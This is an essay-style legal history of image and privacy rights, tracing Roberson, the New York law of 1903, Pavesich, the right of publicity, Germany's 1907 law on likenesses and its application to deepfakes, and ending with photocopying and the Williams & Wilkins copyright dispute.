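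The judges disagreed less than the result suggests. Both accepted that people would keep taking snapshots, and neither wanted to stop newspapers from discussing public affairs. Gray drew the line at commercial use. Parker thought that a judge relying on a general right of privacy could not stop there, but that a legislature could draw the line wherever it liked. His concern was reasonable, since a principle broad enough to cover Roberson's hurt feelings would also cover many people whom newspapers had upset. But the ruling left her with no remedy for a use that hardly anyone defended on its merits.

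### The outcry and the law of 1903

In an editorial of 23 August 1902, the *New York Times* condemned "savage and horrible practices" (quoted in Rosenthal and Werbin, 2018, *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Privacy Law*). One magazine suggested that a tobacco company sell "Chief Justice" cigars with Parker's photograph on them. Lawyers were more divided. Some law journals approved of the ruling, and others regretted it but thought the judges had no choice. The *American Law Review* wrote that the ruling "shocks and wounds the ordinary sense of justice of mankind".

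Five months after the ruling, Denis O'Brien, one of the four judges in the majority, took the unusual step of defending it in the *Columbia Law Review*. He argued that regulating such advertising might do more harm than good, and that any new rule should come from the legislature. He also wondered how a picture of a woman's good looks could hurt her feelings. He called a woman's beauty "her earthly crown" and wrote that applying the rules for land and goods to it would degrade it. O'Brien meant this as praise, but in practice his view left a flour company free to use a woman's picture in its advertising.

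The legislature acted at its next session. The main provision, now section 50 of the New York Civil Rights Law, is a single sentence that had not changed by 2018, according to Rosenthal and Werbin. It makes a person, firm or corporation guilty of a misdemeanour, a minor crime, if four things are true:

1. It uses someone's name, portrait or picture.
2. The person is living.
3. The use is for advertising or "for the purposes of trade".
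4. The user did not first get written consent, from a parent or guardian if the person is a minor.

Section 51 also lets the person sue for an injunction and damages, and a court can award extra damages if the violation was deliberate. Roberson would have won easily under this law, without having to prove that the picture was unflattering, that the advertisement was false or that she had fallen ill.

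Because the law requires written consent, the burden falls on the advertiser. A company cannot defend itself by saying that the sitter never objected or that the photographer gave permission. But the law does not cover taking a picture or publishing it as news. In 1903 it did not cover a person's voice either, though section 51 now does.

A woman soon used the law to win an injunction and damages against the trading-stamp company Sperry & Hutchinson, which had put her portrait in its advertising without her written consent. The company took the case to the US Supreme Court and lost in 1911, in *Sperry & Hutchinson Co v. Rhodes*.

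The new law, passed a year earlier, did not help Parker when he complained about news photographers in 1904, because they were not using his picture to advertise goods. Roberson reminded him that he had no right to stop them, in a letter that ran on the front page of the *New York Times* on 27 July 1904 and was reprinted across the country. She noted that Parker had taken sixteen pages to conclude that she had no rights his court could protect, and wrote that the episode proved the old saying that "it makes a lot of difference whose ox is gored". She also argued that her claim had been much better than his, since she was a "poor girl" who had never courted publicity and he was running for president.

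### Georgia finds the right in natural law

Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, opened the *Atlanta Constitution* and found a recognisable picture of himself beside one of a sickly, badly dressed man. The caption over Pavesich was "Do it now. The man who did," and the other man's was "The man who didn't." A statement under Pavesich's picture said that he had bought life insurance from the New England Mutual Life Insurance Company and was now drawing dividends. He had never owned a policy with the company, whose agent had obtained the negative from a local photographer. Pavesich sued the company, the agent and the photographer for $25,000.

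The trial court dismissed his case, but the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously reinstated it in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905). It was the first time a state's highest court had recognised a right of privacy. Justice Andrew Cobb, who wrote the opinion, agreed with Parker that no court before 1890 had protected privacy under that name, but he disagreed about what followed from that.

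Cobb argued that a judge must apply an old principle to new facts but has no authority to invent a remedy when the principle itself is new, however serious the grievance. He found an old principle in personal liberty, which the English jurist William Blackstone had listed among the absolute rights that people would have even without a government. For Cobb, liberty included choosing when, where and how to appear in public. Since an insurance company could not force Pavesich to stand on exhibition as an advertisement, it could not exhibit his face instead.

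Cobb collected evidence that older law had protected people from unwanted attention. Roman law made it a legal wrong to shout until a crowd gathered around someone, or merely to follow an honest woman. English law punished eavesdroppers who listened under windows and spread what they heard. Cobb thought the bans on unreasonable searches in American constitutions made sense only if people had a right to keep the public out of some of their affairs.

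He also answered Parker's practical worries. Judges and juries drew difficult lines in every area of law, he reasoned, so a few borderline cases were no reason to reject a clear one. He saw no conflict with free speech, because Georgia's constitution protected the right to publish "sentiments", and a picture used to sell insurance expressed none.

Cobb's weakest claim was that privacy comes from natural law, meaning rights that exist whether or not any government has enacted them. He wrote that anyone with a normal intellect recognises this right at once, but four senior judges in New York had not. Cobb could only suggest that they had yielded unconsciously to the conservatism of their profession. The comparison with forced exhibition is stronger, because a reader can accept it without believing in natural law. It is still imperfect, because Pavesich could go wherever he liked while his picture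 hung in a shop.

Cobb may have been trying to close that gap when he wrote that a man whose face an advertiser uses is "in reality a slave without hope of freedom". Many people who had been slaves were still living in Georgia in 1905, and the comparison is absurd next to what they had lived through.

The most useful part of the opinion is its rule on consent, that privacy may be "waived for one purpose and still asserted for another". If Pavesich had displayed his paintings, he would have exposed himself to criticism as an artist, but he would not have given anyone the right to use his face in an advertisement. Most people would apply much the same rule to the beach photograph.

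Pavesich also won on libel, since friends who knew he had no policy would take him for a liar. His privacy win mattered more because it did not depend on the advertisement being false.

### California tries a broader rule

California passed a law on portraits in 1899, four years before New York. The law, reprinted in *Prosser's Privacy Law* (Richards and Solove, 2010), made it a crime to publish the portrait of any living Californian in a newspaper, handbill, poster or book without written consent. The only exceptions were for people holding public office in the state and for convicted criminals. The law also banned caricatures that reflected on a person's honour, virtue, "manhood" or business motives, or that exposed the person to ridicule.

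California's law was older than New York's and covered far more. Most histories call New York's statute the first of its kind, which is fair for a law about advertising. Under California's law, a newspaper would have needed signed consent before printing a picture of a wedding guest, an actress or a defendant who had not been convicted. Its ban on ridicule would also have ruled out most caricatures.

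Richards and Solove call the law short-lived and ineffective. The legislature repealed it in 1915, and the repeal included no explanation. The most likely reason is that the law was too broad, because it made publishing ordinary news pictures a crime when newspapers had been full of them for years.

New York had considered a similar idea in February 1897, when Senator Ellsworth introduced the *Anti-Cartoon Bill* in the State Senate. The bill, which did not become law, would have required consent before any newspaper, magazine or book printed a person's portrait. After Roberson lost, New York's legislators regulated the use of portraits to sell things instead of their publication in general. Advertisers could comply by paying people for signed consent, and newspapers could keep printing portraits without it.

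### Eight states, then thirty-one

Other states were slow to follow Georgia. Kalven compared two editions of the textbook by William Prosser, the leading American scholar of tort law. The 1941 edition listed eight states that recognised a right of privacy. The 1964 edition listed thirty-one, and only a handful that had expressly rejected it. By then American law reports contained about 300 privacy cases.

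The right of privacy took 36 years from the Pavesich ruling to reach eight states, then spread to twenty-three more at an average of one a year. If the rough one-third threshold that Finnemore and Sikkink found among national governments also applies to state courts, the right crossed it sometime in the 1940s or 1950s. The comparison isn't exact, because a government can join a treaty whenever it likes, while a court has to wait until someone sues. A state could be missing from Prosser's list because nobody had sued there.

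The date when the law recognized a right is also poor evidence of when people came to agree about manners. Newspapers and many lawyers were already outraged on Roberson's behalf in 1902, when no state's highest court had yet accepted the right. In most of the country, the public norm preceded the law by decades.

Few of the early cases concerned the gossip press that had angered Warren and Brandeis. Richards and Solove point out that a typical early plaintiff was an ordinary person whose photograph a business had used in advertising without permission, which looks more like an unfair trade practice than an intrusion into family life. Courts did not begin to hold people liable for disclosing true personal facts until the years between the two world wars.

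### Prosser's four wrongs

By 1960 the cases were a muddle. In *Privacy*, Prosser sorted them into four separate wrongs, which he called "tied together by the common name" but otherwise almost unrelated. Work by Richards and Solove and by Kalven describes cases that fit each of the four.

| Wrong | What the wrongdoer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Pries into someone's solitude or private affairs | Tapping a telephone line |
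| Public disclosure | Publicises embarrassing private facts | Posting a sign in Kentucky to announce that Dr Morgan owed $49.67 |
| False light | Gives the public a false impression of someone | Signing a man's name, without his consent, to a telegram urging a governor to defeat a bill |
| Appropriation | Uses someone's name or likeness for their own advantage | Printing Roberson's face on flour advertisements |

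One act can be more than one legal wrong. Duffy's appropriated Peck's face and also put her in a false light, since she did not drink. Each wrong has its own defences and measure of harm. For instance, truth is a defence to a false light claim but not to a claim for disclosing private facts.

Prosser was sceptical about privacy claims and worried that they would swallow up the older law of libel. As chief reporter of the American Law Institute's second summary of tort law, he wrote his four categories into it, and most courts still start from that text. Kalven had expected the scheme to succeed, partly because of "the legal mind's weakness for neat labels". Richards and Solove think that Prosser gave privacy law an order and respectability it had lacked, but that his narrow categories stopped it from adapting to new problems.

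Edward Bloustein, who had defended the 1890 article, objected that Prosser had split up a single wrong, an affront to human dignity. Bloustein and Kalven disagreed most sharply over appropriation. Kalven thought the law should stop advertisers from getting for free what they would normally pay for. On this view, appropriation is a kind of theft, and the natural remedy is to make the advertiser pay the price.

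Bloustein replied that few of the people who sued had faces with any real market value, and he seems to be right about Roberson and Pavesich. Neither was well known, and another pretty young woman or healthy-looking man would have sold just as much flour or insurance. They objected to being used. Kalven conceded that an appropriation case could involve this kind of injury, but still thought the commercial reason made sense by itself. Both reasons had been present from the start, since Gray had written about both mortification and the value of Roberson's face in the same opinion.

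### From dignity to property

The commercial reason suited famous people much better than the dignitary one, because most of them wanted their pictures published and wanted to control who paid. A right of privacy gave them only limited control, since it was personal and could not be sold. A baseball player could agree in writing not to sue a company for using his picture, but that agreement did not let the company stop others from using it.

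Two chewing-gum companies brought this problem to court in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). Haelan had contracts with baseball players that gave it the exclusive right to use their photographs to sell gum. Topps used pictures of some of the same players and argued that New York's statute gave the players only a personal right not to have their feelings hurt, so Haelan had bought nothing it could enforce against a rival.

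The federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that, apart from any right of privacy, a person has a right in the publicity value of a photograph and can grant someone the exclusive privilege of publishing it. He called this the "right of publicity". He observed that many well-known people were not hurt by appearing in advertisements and would feel deprived if they stopped being paid for it. The right is now generally understood as a right to control, and often to sell, the use of one's identity. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed using it against deepfakes.

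The US Supreme Court considered the right in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed a "human cannonball" act that lasted about fifteen seconds. He asked a television reporter at an Ohio fair not to film it. The reporter came back the next day and filmed it anyway, and the station showed the whole act on the evening news. Ohio's highest court decided that the station's freedom to report matters of public interest protected the broadcast.

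The Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four. The majority held that the First Amendment did not entitle a broadcaster to show a performer's entire act without his consent, because people who could watch it free at home would have less reason to pay at the fair. It compared Ohio's right of publicity to patents and copyrights, which reward people for producing something.

Zacchini was willing to be seen, but he wanted to be paid for it. Roberson died at 94, the year he won his case, after a career as a pianist in silent-movie theatres. She never received any money for her picture, and according to the historian Jessica Lake she never tried to profit from her case. The right that grew out of her embarrassment had become most valuable to people who wanted publicity.

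### Whom the law served

The 1903 law best served people like Roberson, who had ordinary faces and no contracts. Kornstein writes that nobody in advertising today would think of using a person's image without "consent, contracts and commission". Mistakes still happen. A Missouri family's Christmas photograph appeared in a Prague shop window, but the shopkeeper's apology suggests that he knew the rule.

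The right of publicity did more for people whose names and faces already sold things. Unknown people can sue too, but they may collect little where the court measures harm by the market price of their likeness.

People who appear in the news got much less. In the cases collected by Chambers' *Time Exposure* (2026), New York courts have repeatedly held that a picture illustrating an article of public interest breaks no law, provided that it has a real relationship to the article and the article is not an advertisement in disguise. The plaintiffs were often people who had become examples of something they were not:

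- A man who was not Irish dressed up for the St Patrick's Day parade and became the cover picture for "The Last of the Irish Immigrants".
- A couple and their six children illustrated an article about caffeine and in vitro fertilisation, though none of the children had been conceived that way.
- A 14-year-old aspiring model posed for a magazine, which used the pictures beside a letter from another girl about getting drunk and having sex with three men.

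All three plaintiffs lost. Under Prosser's scheme their complaints look like false light claims, but New York has only its statute, which covers uses for advertising or trade.

Artists have done nearly as well as newspapers. Arne Svenson photographed his neighbours, including young children, in their homes through the windows of the glass building opposite his own. He exhibited and sold the pictures in galleries, and a New York appeals court dismissed one family's case against him. Yet in 1984 the state's highest court had allowed a mother to sue over an advertisement for a cellulite treatment that showed her and her small daughter wading naked in a stream. The photographer had secretly taken the picture from behind, but the judges held that a jury could find the two recognisable from their hair, build and posture, even though the mother's face was hidden. She could sue because her picture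 was used to advertise a product, whereas Svenson's pictures were art.

The older law of confidence sometimes still protects people when the 1903 law does not. In *Perry v. Rockmore* (2025), a patient sued over photographs of her nose before and after surgery that had appeared on commercial websites. Her claim under the 1903 law failed, but the court found that the doctor had breached a duty of confidentiality. Much the same reasoning had protected Pollard from her photographer in 1888.

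At first the dead had almost no protection. The nephew lost his case over the statue, and in 1899 Michigan's highest court let a company go on selling cigars under a dead man's name and portrait. New York's law of 1903 mentioned only living people. Cobb said explicitly that Georgia had not decided whether a family could prevent the display of a dead relative's picture.

Treating a likeness as property meant that families could inherit control of it. California added a right for the dead in 1984. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, it now lasts 70 years after death and covers people who died as early as 1915. Heirs can use it to refuse an advertiser, but they can also sell the use of a relative's face to an advertiser the relative would have refused.

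## Bismarck's deathbed photograph and the German law of 1907

American law at first gave the dead almost no protection, but in Germany a photograph of a dead man did much to bring about a law protecting people's likenesses. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who had united the country, died at his house near Hamburg on 30 July 1898. Within hours two photographers, Max Priester and Willy Wilcke, bribed a servant, got into the bedroom and photographed the body by magnesium light. Their picture shows Bismarck slumped among pillows with a chamber pot at the bedside. According to McClean's *The Dead Bismarck*, the family had only just left the room and had refused to let even Kaiser Wilhelm II see the body.

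On 2 August the photographers advertised in the newspaper *Tägliche Rundschau* for a buyer or publisher. Newspapers turned the picture down even though no law on likeness required them to, which suggests that editors already expected readers to object. The police seized the plates amid public outrage. Priester went to prison for five months and Wilcke for eight. Bismarck's children also sued to prevent publication and have the pictures destroyed.

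### A ruling based on trespass

The children had no obvious law to rely on. An 1876 statute protected photographs against copying, mainly for the benefit of photographers. It made an exception for commissioned portraits, limiting what the photographer could do with them to protect the person who had ordered the picture, usually the sitter. English contract law had protected Pollard in much the same way. Nobody had ordered the picture of Bismarck, so the exception did not help his children.

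The law of insult was another possible basis for the children's case. In 1898 the Reichsgericht, the German Empire's highest court, had upheld a conviction for insult in a case about a woman secretly photographed in a bathing costume at the women's baths in Cranz, a seaside resort. The culprits had sold paperweights with the photograph on them. The court reasoned that buyers would assume she had agreed to pose and would think less of her. This reasoning did little to help Bismarck's children, because viewers would not assume that he had agreed to be photographed after his death.

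In 1899 the Reichsgericht ruled for the children on a different ground. It found nothing suitable in the local law, which consisted of Hamburg's statutes and a medieval law book, so it turned to Roman law. Under one rule there, the victim of an unlawful act could demand the return of whatever had passed from his control into the wrongdoer's as a result. The photographers had obtained the pictures by trespassing, so the heirs could have them destroyed.

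Most lawyers approved of the result, but many rightly found the reasoning weak. The photographers had not removed anything the family had possessed. The ruling would also not have helped the family if a doctor or an invited mourner had taken the picture, or if someone had taken it from the garden through an open window.

The family received the plate but did not destroy it. The photograph resurfaced after the Second World War, and anyone can now find it on the internet.

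### Rachel and the French law of honour

A French court had decided a similar case forty years earlier without relying on a trespass. The actress Rachel Félix died in 1858, and her family had a photograph taken of her on her deathbed. When a drawing based on it went on sale, the family sued the artist, O'Connell. The court said that the family's right to oppose the reproduction was absolute and came from the respect owed to their grief. It did not say which part of French law contained this right.

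Whitman (2004), in *Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, traces the right to older ideas of honour. In 1819 the politician Pierre-Paul Royer-Collard, who supported a freer press, declared that private life must be "walled off" from it. For some decades men fought duels over breaches of privacy. In 1833, for example, the news that the widowed Duchess of Berry, a royalist prisoner, was pregnant led to several duels, and in one of them a general killed a member of parliament. As duelling declined, such disputes moved into the courts.

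Rachel's was one of at least three French deathbed cases in the 1850s. Judges then extended the right to living people. By 1900 a person in France could object to someone publishing a picture of them, even if someone else owned the copyright.

### Keyssner and Kohler

Before Bismarck died, German scholars were already debating whether people have a right to their own image. In 1896 the lawyer Hugo Keyssner argued that they do, as part of the protection of their personality, and that nobody should be made famous by pictures without permission. The Bismarck case gave his argument a widely known example.

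Josef Kohler, a leading scholar of copyright, thought Keyssner was confused. Kohler argued that painters take nothing from anyone by controlling their pictures, because they have made something new, but that nobody is the author of their own face. He also thought the public was entitled to know what its rulers and other prominent people looked like. He would have stopped publication only if its sole purpose was to cause a scandal or hurt someone.

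Kohler was right that a face is not a work of art, but people can have a right to something they did not create. The law protects their bodies from assault, for example. Kohler's point about prominent people was stronger, and the legislature accepted much of it. The 1907 law adopted Keyssner's rule for people in general and allowed wide exceptions for news.

### What the law says

The statute is dated 9 January 1907 and came into force on 1 July, four years after New York's law on advertising. Its title, *Gesetz betreffend das Urheberrecht an Werken der bildenden Künste und der Photographie*, means "law concerning copyright in works of fine art and photography". According to iRights.info's *200 Years of Photography*, it was the first German law to treat photographs as equal to other forms of art. It also gave a right to the person in the picture, which was odd in a law for the people who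 make pictures. Bienemann (2021), in *Reformbedarf des Kunsturhebergesetzes im digitalen Zeitalter*, suggests that there was no better place for this right, since German courts did not yet recognise a general right protecting personality.

Under Section 22, nobody may distribute or publicly display a person's likeness without that person's consent. If the subject was paid to pose, the law presumes consent in cases of doubt. For ten years after the subject's death, the family must consent, meaning the surviving spouse or partner and the children, or the parents if there is no spouse, partner or child.

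Section 23 lists four exceptions:

1. Pictures from the sphere of contemporary history.
2. Pictures in which people are only incidental to a landscape or other place.
3. Pictures of gatherings, processions and similar events in which the people shown took part.
4. Portraits that nobody commissioned, if distributing or displaying them serves a higher interest of art.

None of these exceptions applies if publication would harm a legitimate interest of the subject or, if the subject has died, of their family. A court therefore asks whether the subject consented, then whether an exception applies, and finally whether a legitimate interest outweighs that exception.

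The exceptions are narrower than they look. Holling (2017), in *Einsatz von Fotos rechtlich absichern*, explains that a gathering must be large enough that individuals do not stand out, and its members must share an intention to take part. Passengers on the same bus or bathers on a beach do not count as a gathering. Under this law, the women of Asbury Park could have stopped people from distributing snapshots of them, but not from taking the snapshots.

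The Bismarck case seems to have influenced the law's remedies. Courts can order the destruction of unlawfully distributed pictures, and of plates and other equipment made solely to reproduce them, even if the distributor did not break the law deliberately or carelessly. The person pictured can instead take over the copies for no more than they cost to make. Unlawful publication is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, but prosecutors act only if someone entitled to file a complaint does so.

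If the law had existed in 1898, Bismarck's children could have relied on it only until 1908. The photograph became public decades later.

### From famous people to newsworthy events

German courts at first read the exception for contemporary history broadly. In 1920 a local court considered a picture of President Friedrich Ebert and his defence minister, Gustav Noske, in bathing trunks at a Baltic resort. It held that their consent was not needed, because both men belonged to contemporary history. In 1929 the Reichsgericht let a cigarette company put pictures of the footballer Tull Harder in its packets without asking him.

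Judges later distinguished two kinds of "person of contemporary history." An "absolute" person, such as a head of state or a film star, was of lasting public interest, so newspapers could publish pictures taken of them in public even when they were off duty. A "relative" person, such as the defendant in a sensational trial, was of interest only in connection with one event.

Two developments after the war strengthened the position of people in photographs. The first was a 1954 ruling about a letter. A newspaper had criticised Hjalmar Schacht, a former minister under Hitler, and his lawyer wrote to demand a correction. The newspaper printed an altered version among its readers' letters, as if the lawyer were giving his own political opinion. The Federal Court of Justice, West Germany's highest civil court, ruled that a writer alone normally decides whether and in what form his words become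 public. Warren and Brandeis had started from the same rule about letters in 1890.

The German court based its decision on the first two articles of the 1949 constitution, which protect human dignity and the free development of personality. It called the resulting right the general right of personality, which has since served as a fallback where no specific rule applies. Whitman traces the idea to nineteenth-century German philosophy, though Germany's experience of Nazism persuaded the courts to adopt it.

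The second development was a long dispute over magazine photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice held that a public figure could have privacy outside her home, but only in a secluded place where she was plainly trying to be alone. This protected Caroline at a secluded table in a garden restaurant, but not while she was riding, cycling or walking to the market. In 1999 the Federal Constitutional Court largely agreed, but gave her stronger protection against published pictures of her with her children.

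Caroline took her case to the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether governments have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention protects private life, and in 2004 the court ruled that Germany had failed to protect Caroline's. It distinguished reporting on politicians at work, which contributes to democratic debate, from pictures of a woman with no public office doing her shopping, which only satisfied readers' curiosity. It also found that the test of a secluded place was too vague, and that it was hard for the person photographed to prove they had met it.

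German courts then changed their test. They had mostly asked whether the person was famous, and now they ask whether the picture and its article together report on an event of public interest. A picture of the goalkeeper Oliver Kahn strolling in Saint-Tropez failed this test. A picture of Caroline's husband, Prince Ernst August of Hanover, on a skiing holiday passed because the article was about his illness. In 2012 the Strasbourg court accepted the new approach in a second case that Caroline brought over a holiday picture published with an article about her father's failing health.

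A magazine can get around the new test by printing a holiday snapshot next to a few lines of serious news. But the courts had corrected a major fault in the law while the words "contemporary history" in the statute stayed the same.

### How the German and American routes differ

In France and Germany, the law of likeness began as a way to protect dignity. Whitman argues that continental lawyers saw two threats to honour, the free press and the free market. In a French case of 1867, the elderly novelist Alexandre Dumas had posed without his jacket in the arms of the actress Adah Isaacs Menken, and the photographer sold the pictures widely. Dumas admitted in court that he had sold the rights. The Paris appeals court still ordered the photographer to sell the rights back, on the ground that a man who had forgotten his dignity could change his mind. German law also lets people withdraw consent,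 but only if their outlook has changed so fundamentally that further publication would violate their personality.

American law moved from privacy towards property, and famous people gained the power to sell the use of their faces. German law differed, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. The actor Paul Dahlke had let a photographer take his picture on a motor scooter for a magazine, and the scooter's manufacturer used it in an advertisement. In 1956 Germany's Federal Court of Justice awarded him the fee he could have charged, only three years after an American court recognised the right of publicity.

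Whitman accepts that many of the leading continental plaintiffs were princesses, and that an American cynic might see the law as protection from paparazzi. He answers that Europeans extended to everyone the respect they once reserved for the upper classes. The Cranz case supports him, since the bather was not a celebrity.

The German law also binds many more people than New York's, which is aimed at advertising and trade, because Section 22 applies to anyone who distributes a likeness. According to guidance by vhs Leipzig (2026), an adult education centre, "distribution" includes passing on a photograph privately. By that standard, the friend who handed round the beach photograph at dinner needed the woman's consent, though a court might infer it from her behaviour. Bienemann doubts that most people who post pictures of others online know the rule, so it may have little effect on everyday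 manners.

Neither law originally restricted taking a picture. By 1907 the Kodak had been on sale for nineteen years, and the photographer at Cranz had worked in secret. This makes it hard to believe the usual explanation for the German omission, that photography was then slow, expensive and conspicuous. In 1959 the West German government proposed a ban on photographing people against their evident wishes, but the bill failed.

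German courts have used the general right of personality to restrict some picture-taking as well. Publishing a likeness without consent is unlawful unless an exception applies, but a judge must weigh both sides' interests before finding that merely taking the picture was wrong. Since 2004 the criminal code has also punished people who secretly photograph others in their homes. American law generally restricts photographers on public streets much less.

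### The 1907 text and generated images

The statute does not limit a likeness to any particular technique. German lawyers apply the word to drawings and sculptures, and even to an actor playing a real person. The subject must be recognisable, but courts set a low bar. They found a goalkeeper recognisable from behind, through the net, because followers of his team would know his build, posture and haircut. On this reading, a generated picture of a recognisable person needs consent just as a photograph does.

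Karabegovic (2026), in *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image*, compares how the two legal traditions treat deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings of people made or altered with AI. He finds that both protect people against unauthorised use of their identity, but that European law protects them more broadly, especially on social media.

The general right of personality covers some of what the statute leaves out. For example, it can apply to a cloned voice, which Section 22 does not cover because a voice is not a picture. The 1954 case is a useful precedent for fakes because the newspaper misrepresented how the lawyer had expressed himself, and a deepfake can do the same using a person's face.

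Other parts of the old text fit badly:

- **Making an image.** Section 22 does not stop anyone from generating a humiliating picture of a colleague and keeping it. The victim would have to rely on the general right and its weighing of interests, which courts developed for people with cameras. Bienemann supports reviving the idea of a rule against making pictures.
- **News.** The exception for contemporary history makes sense for photographs because they show readers what happened. A generated picture of a politician at a meeting that never took place looks like news but records nothing. Courts can still stop it by finding that it harms a legitimate interest, but this depends on judgment in each case.
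- **Equipment.** The destruction rule covers plates and moulds that serve only to reproduce the unlawful picture. A general image model has countless other uses, so the rule probably does not reach it. It might reach a small model that someone has trained to produce one person's face.
- **The dead.** Ten years was a reasonable guess at how long a family would grieve. It gives no protection to someone who died twenty years ago and whose face a company now wants to animate.

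European data protection law further complicates the position, because a digital picture of a recognisable living person is usually personal data. Bienemann finds in *Das Kunsturhebergesetz und die Datenschutzgrundverordnung* that five years after the EU's general data protection regulation took effect, lawyers were still unsure how the 1907 rules applied alongside it. The regulation also exempts purely personal and household activities, so it may not help against a fake that someone makes at home and shows to nobody.

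Denmark's government has proposed a separate rule for digital imitations, while Germany still relies largely on the 1907 text and the general right of personality. Karabegovic concludes that neither the European nor the American right fully solves the structural problems that keep deepfake victims from effective protection. Under the German statute, the victim herself has to discover the picture and find out who distributed it, and prosecutors cannot act more than three years after the last unlawful act.

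## The photocopier and the norms of copying other people's papers

The photocopier weakened people's control over documents more than over images of their faces. Most complaints came from publishers, who were happy for strangers to read their journals but wanted to sell them the copies. People with private or secret papers did not want strangers to read them at all.

Copyright gives authors, or publishers who have acquired their rights, control over the copying and sale of a work for a limited time. American judges had made an exception, called fair use, that allowed some copying without permission. It clearly covered a critic who quoted a few lines, but before the 1970s no court had decided whether it covered a machine copy of a whole article.

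### One copy for each scholar

Scholars had always copied passages by hand in libraries, and publishers had not seriously objected. By the 1930s libraries could copy pages for them with microfilm or a Photostat, a large camera that photographed pages directly onto light-sensitive paper. Nobody was sure this was legal. In 1908 the Library of Congress had told its readers that "photographing is freely permitted", even of "articles bearing claim of copyright". But in 1933, according to the American Historical Association (1990), the Library and the Register of Copyrights concluded that a library would infringe copyright by making photocopies for its readers.

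Two scholarly bodies, the Social Science Research Council and the American Council of Learned Societies, had set up a joint committee on research materials. In 1935 it reached a settlement with the National Association of Book Publishers that became known as the Gentlemen's Agreement. The text appears in the Court of Claims' *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973). A library could give a scholar a single photographic copy of part of a book or periodical, provided that:

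- the scholar stated in writing that the copy was for research only and took the place of a loan or a handwritten transcript;
- the library warned the scholar in writing against misusing it;
- the library made no profit.

Libraries were to refuse orders so large that the copy would replace buying the book.

The agreement did not have the force of law. Two groups with opposed interests had negotiated it, whereas press photographers later wrote their professional codes for themselves. Weinberg (1975), in *The Photocopying Revolution and the Copyright Crisis*, thought it had probably guided most large American libraries ever since.

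It worked mainly because copying was slow and expensive. Nichols, one of the judges in the 1973 case, remembered that a Photostat cost about two dollars a page when he was a lawyer in the 1930s. Hardly anyone would have paid about $20 to copy a ten-page article just to avoid buying the journal, so publishers gave up very little and librarians had few readers to police.

No journal publisher seems to have joined the talks. Even so, librarians regularly interpreted "part" of a periodical to include a whole article, which was usually what a scientist wanted.

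The norms of copying papers first came under strain during the Second World War at the Army Medical Library, which later became the National Library of Medicine (NLM). According to NLM, the library had been microfilming articles for readers since 1937, and in wartime it copied entire journals for the armed forces. Its director, Harold Jones, then forbade the staff to copy whole issues, or any article less than six months old, without the copyright owner's written permission. A few years later, a new director discovered that the library had copied a complete copyrighted book.

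### What the Xerox 914 changed

Chester Carlson, who worked in a New York patent department, made the first xerographic copy in 1938. In xerography, light reflected from a page onto an electrically charged surface removes the charge wherever the page is white, so the remaining charge has the shape of the letters. Powdered ink sticks to the charged areas, and heat fixes the powder onto ordinary paper.

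The Haloid company, which soon renamed itself Xerox, brought out an office version in 1959. The company named it the 914 after the largest sheet it could copy, 9 by 14 inches. Unlike most rival copiers, the 914 didn't need coated paper or wet chemicals. It made about seven copies a minute at the press of a button, and customers could rent it and pay by the copy.

Americans made 3.6 billion copies in 1962 and 27.5 billion in 1967, according to figures Weinberg collected. She estimated that Xerox-type machines were producing some 50 billion pages a year by 1975. Copying also became cheaper, and in 1970 the library of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main medical research organisation, spent $86,000 to copy about 930,000 pages, or roughly nine cents a page.

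Large libraries had started copying in bulk slightly earlier. In 1957 NLM rented a Copyflo, a Xerox machine that printed 32 pages a minute from microfilm. That year NLM's director, Frank Rogers, complained that free photocopying had "developed beyond reasonable bounds". More than half the requests in a two-month study were for articles published in 125 common journals in the previous five years. Rogers thought that printing presses should meet this kind of demand.

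But a library like NLM still had staff who could refuse a request. The 1935 agreement depended on librarians to take the scholar's written statement and give the warning. Anyone could use an office copier without seeing a librarian. By 1966, US government offices had about 55,000 copiers. A handbook for government managers that year compared copying laws to speed limits because "people forget they are there", and named copyright as the most frequently violated of these laws.

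### Two cents a page

Williams & Wilkins, a family-owned company in Baltimore, published 37 medical journals. Around 1962 its officers learned how much libraries were copying. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) sent free photocopies of articles to any library that asked, and called them "loans" although nobody had to return them. NLM invited a company official to discuss the copying. The company accepted the limits NLM had set on its copying, but asked for a royalty of two cents a page.

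Martin Cummings, NLM's director from the mid-1960s, thought his library could probably afford the royalty but that smaller libraries could not. He also worried that the price might rise to five or ten cents. In 1967 NLM stopped copying the company's journals for about a month, then started again and counted the pages for 90 days. It would have owed $250 to $300, which means it had copied 12,500 to 15,000 pages. Cummings later called the amount a "surprisingly small sum". A year's royalties would have come to little more than $1,000, while NLM's 1969 budget for interlibrary loans was $166,152. Tracking the payments might have cost more than the payments themselves.

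The company sued the government in February 1968 over eight articles that NLM and the NIH library had copied for doctors and researchers. Under the law on claims against the government, it could win money but not an order to stop the copying. In 1972 the trial judge, James Davis, found for the company. The full Court of Claims reversed his decision by four votes to three in November 1973.

Judges deciding whether a use is fair usually consider its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. The majority thought the purpose favoured the libraries, which made no profit and served medical research. The libraries had copied whole articles, but the majority saw no fixed rule against this, since people had always copied out whole poems and songs for friends and lovers. The majority also gave weight to the libraries' own limits. Both normally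 supplied one copy of an article per request and refused to copy whole issues. NLM would not send anyone outside the government a recent article from any of 104 widely available journals, including all four in the lawsuit.

The two sides disagreed most about the market. Subscriptions to *Medicine*, one of the four journals, had risen from about 2,800 in 1959 to 5,400 in 1969, and the other three had grown too. The majority wanted proof, but the company had never studied how copying affected its sales, and its chairman relied on "general business common sense". The majority thought researchers who could not get photocopies would probably take notes, wait for the library's copy or read less, and few would buy more journals.

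Chief Judge Cowen, dissenting, replied that the two libraries' copying "dwarfs the output of many small publishing companies". NLM allowed only one copy per request, but it still copied the same article for one library after another on consecutive days. To show how single copies add up, trial judge Davis cited a 1967 report's observation that the world was becoming overpopulated even though babies are born one at a time. The dissenters also pointed out that the company wanted to be paid and had never asked the libraries to stop copying.

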